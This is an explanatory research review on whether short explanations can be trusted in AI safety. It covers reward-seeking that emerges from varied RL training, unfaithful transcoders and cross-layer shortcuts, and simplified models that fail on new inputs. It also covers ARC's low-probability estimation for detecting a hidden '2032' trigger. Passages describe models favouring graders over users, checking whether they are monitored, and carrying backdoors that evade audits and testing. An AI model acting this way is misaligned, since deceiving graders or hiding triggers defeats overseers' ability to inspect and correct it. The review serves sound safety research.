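More varied training can favor reward-seeking over local skills. If developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among 100 tasks, and local skills learned on one task don't help on another, each local skill gets 1% of the training. If reasoning about reward carries over to other tasks at half strength, it gets the equivalent of 1% + 99 × 0.5%, or 50.5%, on every task. In simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, reward-seeking could win even from a very low starting probability if the training was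 varied enough, though lower starting probabilities required more variety.

The result assumes that reasoning about reward earns more reward at the start than the local skills do, and that it transfers between tasks at least as well. *Physics of RL* calls several of its simplifications unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds. Arithmetic also transfers well and is harmless, as one reader pointed out, so varied training tasks favour general abilities of every sort. A model can also earn high reward without thinking about reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training task.

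*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces the toy model with a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the change in how often a model shows a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups with real language models. They want such measurements to give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that are still mostly qualitative. The toy model's argument about variety would be a natural one to test.

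If the toy model is right about variety, it weakens the common hope that simpler solutions are safer. Developers vary the training tasks so that models will learn general rules instead of memorising special cases, and a general rule usually has a shorter explanation than a long list of cases. But "Find out what the grader wants and do that" is also a very short general rule, and there are signs that models learn something like it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

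A trait can also spread without being simple or useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The researchers gave some actions a trait that didn't affect reward. The trait spread during training when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. They explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait depends on its covariance with success. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not spread. So an increase in a bad habit doesn't by itself show that training preferred it for its simplicity.

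Training can also move toward more complex solutions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tracked an agent in a gridworld, a simple game played on a board of squares. It measured the agent's regret, which is how far its reward fell short of the best possible, and used the local learning coefficient to measure its complexity. Regret fell in sudden steps, and complexity rose with each one. A developer who stopped training early, or penalised complexity heavily enough to prevent the later steps, would have kept a simpler agent that did less of what the reward was meant to encourage.

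## Can a short explanation describe a mechanism the model does not use?

Researchers also use training to produce explanations, and they usually build in a preference for short ones. They train a second, more readable network to imitate the model, then explain that network. They need the second network because sparse autoencoders describe only the model's activations, not its computation.

### Reading an imitation

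Much of a language model's computation happens in its MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), blocks of simple neurons that alternate with the attention layers. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is a wider layer that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large dictionary of features with only a few active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

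‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

for each input x. The first term is the squared difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term the "faithfulness loss", but it only checks that the outputs agree.

The sparsity penalty favors short explanations. To explain a layer's output, someone has to look at its active features, and the penalty keeps their number small.

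Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders gives a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for an 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that were very easy for the original or that it got wrong. To study a prompt, they add correction terms that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, and then graph which features influenced which. They stress that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different mechanism.

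*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can diverge from the original model's mechanism even when it has only one layer to imitate. There is still some reason for optimism, because a transcoder has to match the original after every layer, which leaves it less freedom than matching only the final answer would. Olah compares this to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm.

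### A feature that memorises

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value. It uses two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x is −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4.

When the training data are random lists, a transcoder finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one list, p, appear again and again. It has a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. With p making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that recognises p and outputs p:

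p × ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b),

where w and b are numbers set in training. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer respond to p. The original network has nothing like this. It treats p like any other list, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network has not.

This happens because the faithful explanation of p needs three active features, one for each 1, while the memorising feature handles p alone. That saves two active features whenever p appears, or 0.1 per input on average. If p were rare, the average saving would be almost nothing, and without the sparsity penalty there would be no reason to use fewer active features. Olah varied both the repetition and the penalty, and found that their product controls whether memorising features form.

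Counting the length of the dictionary as well would not solve the problem. Suppose it takes 10 bits to list an active feature and 1,000 bits to add a new feature to the dictionary. The memorising feature saves 20 bits each time p appears, an average of one bit per input, so after 1,000 inputs it has saved as many bits as it took to add. With more inputs than that, minimum description length would select it. A good compressor should exploit the frequency of p, but that regularity is in the data and gives no information about the network.

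### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms agree on p but respond differently to small changes. With w = 1 and b = 2, the memorising feature outputs 1, 1, 1 on p. If the first input number falls to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1, 1, but the memorising feature outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 because it depends only on the sum of the inputs.

A layer's Jacobian is a table of these responses. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. For the first three numbers of p, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian has 1s in all nine places. The six extra 1s mean that each output depends on inputs that should not affect it.

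Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the transcoder's training loss. The full tables would take a lot of computation for a large model, since even a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has almost 590,000 entries in each. Olah instead compares how the two layers respond to a change in a random direction, which gives the same result on average. In his toy model this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

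Comparing Jacobians makes more sense than comparing weights directly. Reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the computation or the Jacobian.

Olah also points out two weaknesses. First, a transcoder might largely avoid the penalty by giving a feature large weights and a high threshold. The feature would rarely be active, so it would add little to the penalty, but it would still have a large effect on the Jacobian. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include small side effects that a good explanation should leave out. Nobody knows how close the match needs to be, and Olah describes all of his results as preliminary.

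In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues have since compared the Jacobians of real transcoders with those of the layers they imitate. The match seemed to get worse as transcoders got larger. A design that switches whole linear transformations on and off, instead of single features, matched better. One likely reason is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the original layer may respond to changes in many more.

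*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a similarity of about 0.3 (1 would be a perfect match) for transcoders of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy individual neurons of the original. The other features reached only about 0.05 alone, and they were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Some of the shortfall from 1 may be due to the harmless side effects that Olah describes. But people use transcoders to get something more readable than neurons, and the evidence that a feature is in the model is weakest for the features that do not copy neurons.

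### Two steps explained as one

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to avoid listing the same concept many times. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, using a separate set of output weights (a decoder) for each. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. In the graphs of a single prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

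The shorter, cross-layer graph also left out an interaction that may occur in the model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer explanation is unfaithful.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a network whose mechanism they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ and each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

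e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If c and d also differ, either g or h is 1, so the sum is 2 and i = 1, meaning "true". If c and d are the same, the sum is 1, so i = 0. The network therefore computes the two XORs and then combines them.

Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder became a lookup table that gets i directly from a, b, c and d, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each detect one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate results and the final answer at once. The other four detect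 when one of the XORs is false.

An experiment can show that the explanation is wrong about the network. Cutting the connection between the layers sets i to 0 for every input, because the second layer no longer receives e, f, g and h. If the network worked as the lookup table describes, it would have no second step, and cutting the connection would not change the answer.

The lookup table is shorter than the network by some measures but not others. It has one step instead of two, and on a true input it uses one active feature where the network uses three neurons. But it has eight features in total, and the network has five neurons.

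### Why the shortcut costs so little

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for each feature is proportional to

tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a),

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all its decoders joined into one long vector. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1.

If c × ‖W‖ × a is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, its penalty is tanh(2), or about 0.96. Adding an equally long decoder for a second layer makes the joined vector √2 times as long and raises the penalty to about 0.99, an increase of 0.03. Using a separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96, about thirty times as much. In versions of the method that only limit the number of active features, extra decoders don't count toward the limit.

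The transcoder has to activate some first-layer features to imitate the first layer. Using those same features to produce the second layer's output as well requires fewer active features than adding new ones for the true second step.

One objection is that shallow shortcuts usually need many more parts. If the network combined ten XORs instead of two, it would need 21 neurons, while a lookup table would need 1,024 features for the true cases alone. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be impractical for larger problems. However, the penalty applies to active features, and only one of those 1,024 would have to be active on any true input. The size of the dictionary would limit the shortcut, and researchers keep making dictionaries larger.

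Lange and colleagues suggest penalising the length of each decoder separately, so that the penalty for 16 equal decoders would be 16 times the penalty for one, rather than four times. They had not tested this. A reader who tried something similar on the Qwen 3 language model saw little change in how features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow shortcuts within those layers.

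### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a large language model well enough to repeat the test directly, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut. If training barely penalizes extra decoders, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on features in early layers. In the cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way spread their active features evenly, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from GPT-2 itself.

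They also traced which layers contributed to the most likely next word in Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily through the model. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of them came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two kinds of transcoder came from different research groups and may differ in other ways.

The two graphs can give very different explanations of the same answer. Gemma 2 2B correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence, with "sell". The per-layer graph has one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with a little memorisation. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features and connects the answer almost directly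 to individual words in the prompt, which suggests pure memorisation.

Lange and colleagues tested the verb features on new text. The features responded to 11 of 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 that didn't. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that such tests are valuable because the features belong to the transcoder but the effect appears in the original model, so a stand-in that misdescribes the original will tend to predict effects that don't occur. The test shows that the original responds to the verb features, but not that it normally uses them to complete the licence. Lange and colleagues concede that the model may instead have memorised the text, in which case the intermediate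 step is an artefact of the per-layer transcoder.

Tests on the original model can also favour the wrong explanation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of model circuits of equal size. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored better on a standard measure. Researchers calculate this score by replacing the signals from outside the circuit, which may make the parts inside behave abnormally.

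Later work on cross-layer transcoders partly supports Lange and colleagues. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a transcoder for Qwen3-8B distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers. Some early layers got more features than their difficulty seemed to justify (such as 13.8 in the third layer), while the last layer got 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little downside. But the middle layers, which are the hardest to imitate, got the most features, so the extreme pattern in GPT-2 may not be typical. Shabalin and Piotrowski report what they call preliminary evidence from two other models that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the original model.

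The usual scores don't reveal the problem. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on an answer passes only through features, not correction terms. Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and per-layer ones 0.37, so the kind more prone to skipping steps looks better.

Per-layer transcoders can produce lookup tables too. *The circuits research landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that transcoders explain addition through features for particular combinations of digits, such as a 6 and a 9 giving a result that ends in 5. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the clock-face network. The lookup table describes each sum correctly but misses the method they share. It isn't a short explanation either. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* warns that explaining everything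 in a model this way would probably take an astronomical number of features.

### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

One reader of Lange and colleagues' study argued that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the XOR network on numbers other than +1 and −1. If a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network's e is 3 and i is 2, so it outputs "true" even though c and d are equal. The two-step explanation predicts this mistake. The lookup table could predict such outputs correctly only by luck, because its training never covered inputs like these.

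Lange and colleagues agreed that a faithful replacement should also work on other data, but they consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. A machine can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school and get the same answer for every pair of numbers, so an explanation can predict every answer correctly and still name the wrong method. Another reader objected that a single layer could compute the whole XOR expression, so a one-step explanation might be good enough. Lange and colleagues replied that the purpose of a transcoder is to show how this network solves the problem, and this network uses two steps.

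Developers alter models by fine-tuning them or removing components they consider harmful, and two explanations that predict the same output for every input can predict different effects from an alteration. In the XOR network, for example, a developer who relied on the lookup table would think the connection was safe to cut. The critics' objection is reasonable if the only purpose of an explanation is to predict outputs.

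### What a clean replacement model rules out

Olah divides complaints about transcoders into those about faithfulness and those about simplicity, which is whether the transcoder describes the true mechanism in the cleanest way. Olah worries more about poor faithfulness, which can lead researchers to false conclusions. Poor simplicity makes a model slower to understand, but what researchers learn is still true. In both toy models, the pressure for sparsity made the explanation simpler in one respect by making it less faithful.

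Barez and colleagues consider a safety check in which researchers search a replacement model for circuits that carry out deception and find none. The researchers can conclude only that the replacement has no such circuit, because the original model may compute the same outputs in another way.

The sparsity penalty could make this kind of miss more likely. Suppose a model checks whether anyone is monitoring it, and the check gives the same result on all the text used to train the transcoder. A separate feature for the check would add to the penalty but barely improve the imitation, so the transcoder might well leave it out. A clean replacement model would then be almost as likely for a deceptive model as for an honest one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

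Barez and colleagues suggest testing replacements with interchange interventions. Researchers take an internal value from a run on one input, insert it into a run on another, and check whether the original and the replacement change in the same way. Barez and colleagues also propose looking for a mathematical limit on how much two mechanisms can differ when one reproduces the other to a given accuracy. For cross-layer transcoders, that limit would have to depend on more than accuracy, because the reproduction in the XOR network was perfect but used the wrong mechanism.

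## Can a short explanation that fits the data miss rare or new inputs?

Researchers fit most explanations to a sample of inputs, and a model may behave differently on inputs outside the sample. Even a perfect match on the sample doesn't rule this out.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, give an example from neuroscience. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. When researchers switched to natural scenes, they found cells that respond only to an object moving differently from its background, which no experiment with bars and grids could have shown. Friedman and colleagues tested systematically whether simplified versions of neural networks also miss behavior that appears only on new kinds of input.

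### Simplified networks on familiar and new data

Their first task was to close brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is "}". They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer learned to compute how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second learned to use that depth to find the most recent bracket still open. The networks were almost always right on strings with new arrangements of brackets, and right about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

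The second layer compares lists of numbers, one for each position in the string, to select the positions it uses. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists with two methods common in interpretability research. Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most. Clustering sorts the lists into groups and replaces each list with the average of its group. They chose the directions and groups using 1,000 strings from the training data.

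On familiar arrangements of brackets, a version with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original network. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. A version with eight directions failed on cases at depths of 11 and 12 that the original got right. The simplified versions seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the network needs for unfamiliar strings. Anyone relying on them would underestimate what the network had learned.

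The second task was to predict the next character in computer code. The networks trained on Java functions, and Friedman and colleagues tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original network got right. It consistently stayed the same more often in Java than in the other languages. The biggest effect came from a head that helps the network repeat a word from earlier in the function. With that head simplified, the prediction of repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in the new languages.

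The gap was small for spaces and keywords. There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap was largest where the network had to use one particular piece of information precisely, as it also must when checking for a specific trigger.

The networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that adding unfamiliar examples to the data used for simplifying might narrow the gap. However, dimensionality reduction could still discard a feature that is important for new inputs if that feature accounts for little of the variation.

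### When the simplified version does better than the network

A third simplification used no data. The second layer of the bracket networks puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues made it put all its attention there. The simplified version matched the original network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

The improvement came partly from cases where the network attended mostly to the right bracket but attended to other brackets enough to get the answer wrong. The simplified version ignores the other brackets, so it doesn't make the mistake. The short explanation "It finds the last open bracket and closes it" is mostly correct, but it predicts success on strings where the network fails.

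This is usually the worse error for safety because it hides a failure. Underestimating a network's ability can also be dangerous if that ability is harmful.

*Certified Circuits* (2026), which presents a way to find model circuits with stability guarantees, reports a similar difference on familiar data. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the circuits used about a third of an image-recognition network. At their best, they classified 95% of the photographs correctly when run alone, compared with 78% for the whole network. The circuit is therefore right where the network is wrong on at least 17% of the photographs. Circuits from an earlier method were twice as large and got 83% right, which is closer to the network's accuracy. The smaller circuits may be better classifiers, but they can't explain the mistakes that the network makes and they don't.

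Measuring how well an explanation transfers to new data is also hard. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task stays faithful on another. Each variant has only 200 test prompts, so the faithfulness score varies by chance, and the method counts a transfer as a failure only if the score drops by more than this noise. For one variant the noise was about 122 percentage points, so even a large drop could be due to chance. The noise was this large because the score is divided by the difference in performance between the full model and a circuit with no components, and the two performed almost equally well on that variant.

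### Why the shortest explanation leaves out a trigger

Friedman and colleagues could write down the unfamiliar inputs they wanted to test, but with a deceptive model, nobody may know which inputs to try. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. The model behaves exactly as its developers want unless the year is 2032, when it does something completely different. Developers could test it on newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might detect from the inconsistencies that it is being tested.

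Minimum description length doesn't help here if the data are the model's behaviour. Suppose that L bits are enough to explain what the model ordinarily does, and that describing the trigger and its effect takes another 200 bits. If the trigger never occurs in the data, the two explanations compare as follows:

without the trigger: L bits
with the trigger: L + 200 bits

The rule selects the explanation that leaves out the trigger, and more data of the same kind won't change that. This explanation already predicts the model's good behaviour on ordinary inputs, so its advantage is 200 bits whether there are ten such inputs or ten billion. In Hilton's Boolean circuit, by contrast, ordinary inputs were enough to select the full explanation, because every TRUE output was a little surprising without it.

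Suppose the trigger occurs in one input in a million. Listing each occurrence as an exception then takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits. After k occurrences, the first explanation has a total length of L + 20k bits, while the second still has L + 200. Describing the trigger therefore makes the total shorter only after more than about ten occurrences, which takes around ten million inputs.

More generally, if the description of the trigger takes t bits and the trigger occurs with probability p, the description pays for itself after about

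t / log₂(1/p) occurrences, or t / (p log₂(1/p)) inputs.

For a one-in-a-billion trigger, seven occurrences are enough, since each carries about 30 bits. But collecting seven would take about seven billion inputs.

With fewer occurrences than that, the shortest explanation still lists the exceptions, and a careful reader would want to investigate them. That safeguard disappears if researchers accept the shortest explanation that meets some minimum level of faithfulness. An explanation that only has to match the model on 99.9% of inputs can omit up to a thousand exceptions per million inputs.

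Suppose two models behave alike except that one has the one-in-a-million trigger, and researchers explain what each does on 100,000 random inputs. There is about a 90% chance that none of those inputs contains the trigger, in which case both models get the same short explanation. That explanation therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of a model having no trigger, which is barely any evidence. With three million inputs, the ratio rises to about 20. But that evidence comes from the absence of misbehaviour in a large sample, and the researchers would have it without any explanation. The calculation also assumes that the trigger is as common in testing as in use, but the 2032 trigger might never occur before 2032 and then occur all the time.

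### Describing the weights instead

Researchers could instead ask for an explanation of the weights. The trigger is in the weights even if it never fires, so a complete description of the weights has to include it.

However, the machinery for a trigger may be a very small part of the description. A model with a billion weights, at eight bits each, takes 8 billion bits to write down. If the trigger uses 10,000 weights, it accounts for 80,000 of those bits, or one part in 100,000. A description that left out 0.1% of the bits could omit a hundred triggers of that size. Measuring the total length wouldn't expose the trigger either, because a model without one could easily be 80,000 bits longer for some harmless reason. Requiring every bit to be correct would keep the trigger in, but the description would then be as long as the weights, and nothing in it would distinguish the trigger from the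 rest.

There might also be no practical way to recognise the trigger in the finished weights. Cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated, and ARC notes that analysing a model's weights would be hopeless if someone had obfuscated them. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to scramble weights to this degree, but ARC wants methods that work in the worst case. It therefore proposes to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

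### Explaining a model while it trains

In ARC's plan, an estimator uses the explanation built up during training to calculate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers then train the model to lower that estimate, without having to see a catastrophe first. ARC calls the estimation step low-probability estimation when the event is too rare to find by running the model on random inputs.

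Hilton explains how it might work for the 2032 model. If developers can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032, they could write many versions, with the president's name and other details filled in at random. Suppose one neuron in the model checks the president's name, two others check other details, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. An algorithm that found this structure could detect that misbehaviour was possible without finding an article that activates all three neurons. Developers would only need to produce a range of articles that might contain the trigger, which is easier than finding the trigger itself.

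Independent work also supports studying the training process. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers too often treat a finished model as a fixed object and ask only what it does. They cite evidence that copies of a model saved partway through training are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will memorise. They also describe a finding that a smooth curve of average error can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which become visible only when researchers separate the error by type of example. This makes ARC's task harder, because a program that monitored only the average could miss a rare behaviour as it formed.

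ARC's standard, that an explanation should allow estimates at least as accurate as random sampling, comes from a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the principle, every network has an explanation that meets this standard and is at most a fixed multiple of the network's size. With about the computing time of N runs, the estimate of the network's average output has to satisfy

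average squared error ≤ variance of the output / N,

which is the accuracy that N random runs would give. The average is over random variants of the question. In a more practical version, finding the explanation must also take no more than a fixed multiple of the time spent on training. If it took exactly as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

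The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is that the algorithm must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes n binary digits as input, the explanation predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Random sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 observed outputs but still predicting an average of 0 for the rest, because there is no structural reason to expect them to be the same. This rule is meant for deceptive models, whose good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

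ARC makes an exception for facts about the world, where it accepts sampling. Analyzing the weights cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. ARC accepts this because training may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing except perhaps deliberate tampering has shaped the world's data to do so.

Matching sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability p, the variance is about p, so N random runs give an average squared error of about p/N. An algorithm that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. It therefore meets the accuracy requirement for events too rare to find by sampling. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, because they have so much structure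 to exploit. That may be right, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

### Would the explanation include deception?

ARC recommends David Matolcsi's critique of the plan to its readers. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, asks how the search for an explanation should divide its limited computing time.

Some of a model's behaviour needs no explanation beyond its training data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. Other facts have deeper explanations that the model lacks. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for connecting the two facts could spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics. But the search can't treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a basic fact, because deception could be the reason for the good behaviour.

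The search therefore needs a score that rewards explaining deception but not explaining other things that make no difference to performance. Matolcsi doesn't see how to construct one. Deceptive reasoning may not improve the model's performance in training, and including it may not shorten the explanation. The 200-bit trigger poses the same problem, since including it lengthens the explanation without saving any bits elsewhere.

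One reply is that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, but it learns a workable division by reducing its error. A search for explanations that ran alongside training might accept the facts the network memorises as basic and keep explaining the rest.

This reply is fairly convincing for a model that works out on each input that good behaviour serves its goal. That reasoning produces the good behaviour, so a faithful explanation of the behaviour has to include it. The reply is less convincing for the 2032 model, because its check gives the same answer on every training input and the good behaviour would be the same without it. The search would have to explain a part of the network that contributes nothing to the results being explained.

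ARC has considered directing the search with a catastrophe detector, a second system that flags any catastrophic outputs from the model. The search would then look for an explanation of why the detector almost never raises an alarm, starting from the detector and working back to the parts of the model that could set it off. This would make the 2032 check relevant to the search. But ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might fool it, and when Matolcsi wrote, ARC had no method for tracing an alarm back through the model.

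### How far low-probability estimation has got

The first experiments on language models did not favour ARC's approach. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose a token and estimated how often the model would rank it first on random text of a certain kind, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to the computing time of 65,536 runs, so random sampling would almost always have missed the chosen token.

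One group of methods, importance sampling, looks for inputs that produce the token. It draws inputs from a different distribution in which the token is more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, the method counts each token it produces as a thousandth of an occurrence.

The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, is closer to ARC's ideas. It records the model's final activations on n random inputs and splits each into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the token. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

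Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop methods like the other approach, because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the behaviour. If finding one is as hard as finding an input that makes a cryptographic function produce a chosen output, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero.

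Using the same models, Parulekar and Liu found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that this already happens with ordinary tokens. For the rarest ones, importance sampling often found no suitable input and estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which hid the problem. Nobody could make that adjustment in practice, because the true probabilities are what the method is supposed to estimate. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

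Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a population of typical activations and discards those furthest from producing the token. It then copies and slightly varies the rest, and repeats the process until some of them produce the token. The estimates were less biased than those from quadratic logit decomposition, though the errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the method's assumptions about typical activations were wrong.

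Which method is best depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error. The score that Wu and Hilton used is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Under this score quadratic logit decomposition beats Parulekar and Liu's method, because overestimating is safer. When the penalties are roughly equal, the newer method wins on the one-layer and four-layer models and about ties on the two-layer model. For catastrophes, a method that errs on the high side seems preferable, unless it raises so many false alarms that developers start to ignore it.

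All of these methods run the model on samples or search for activations, and none explains how the earlier layers work. ARC's strongest result so far does use the whole network, but the network is untrained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Their algorithm starts with the averages and correlations of the input numbers and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. More detailed versions also track how the activations depart from a bell-shaped distribution.

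In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers of that width, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again in wider networks.

They also tested rare events, defined as an output above a high threshold. Using the computing time of about 5,700 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. Random sampling with the same budget would usually return an estimate of zero. The algorithm outperformed the other methods they tried down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

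A network with random weights has no hidden trigger, because training has put no structure into it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge and expect that handling them will require a record of the training. When they used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because its estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

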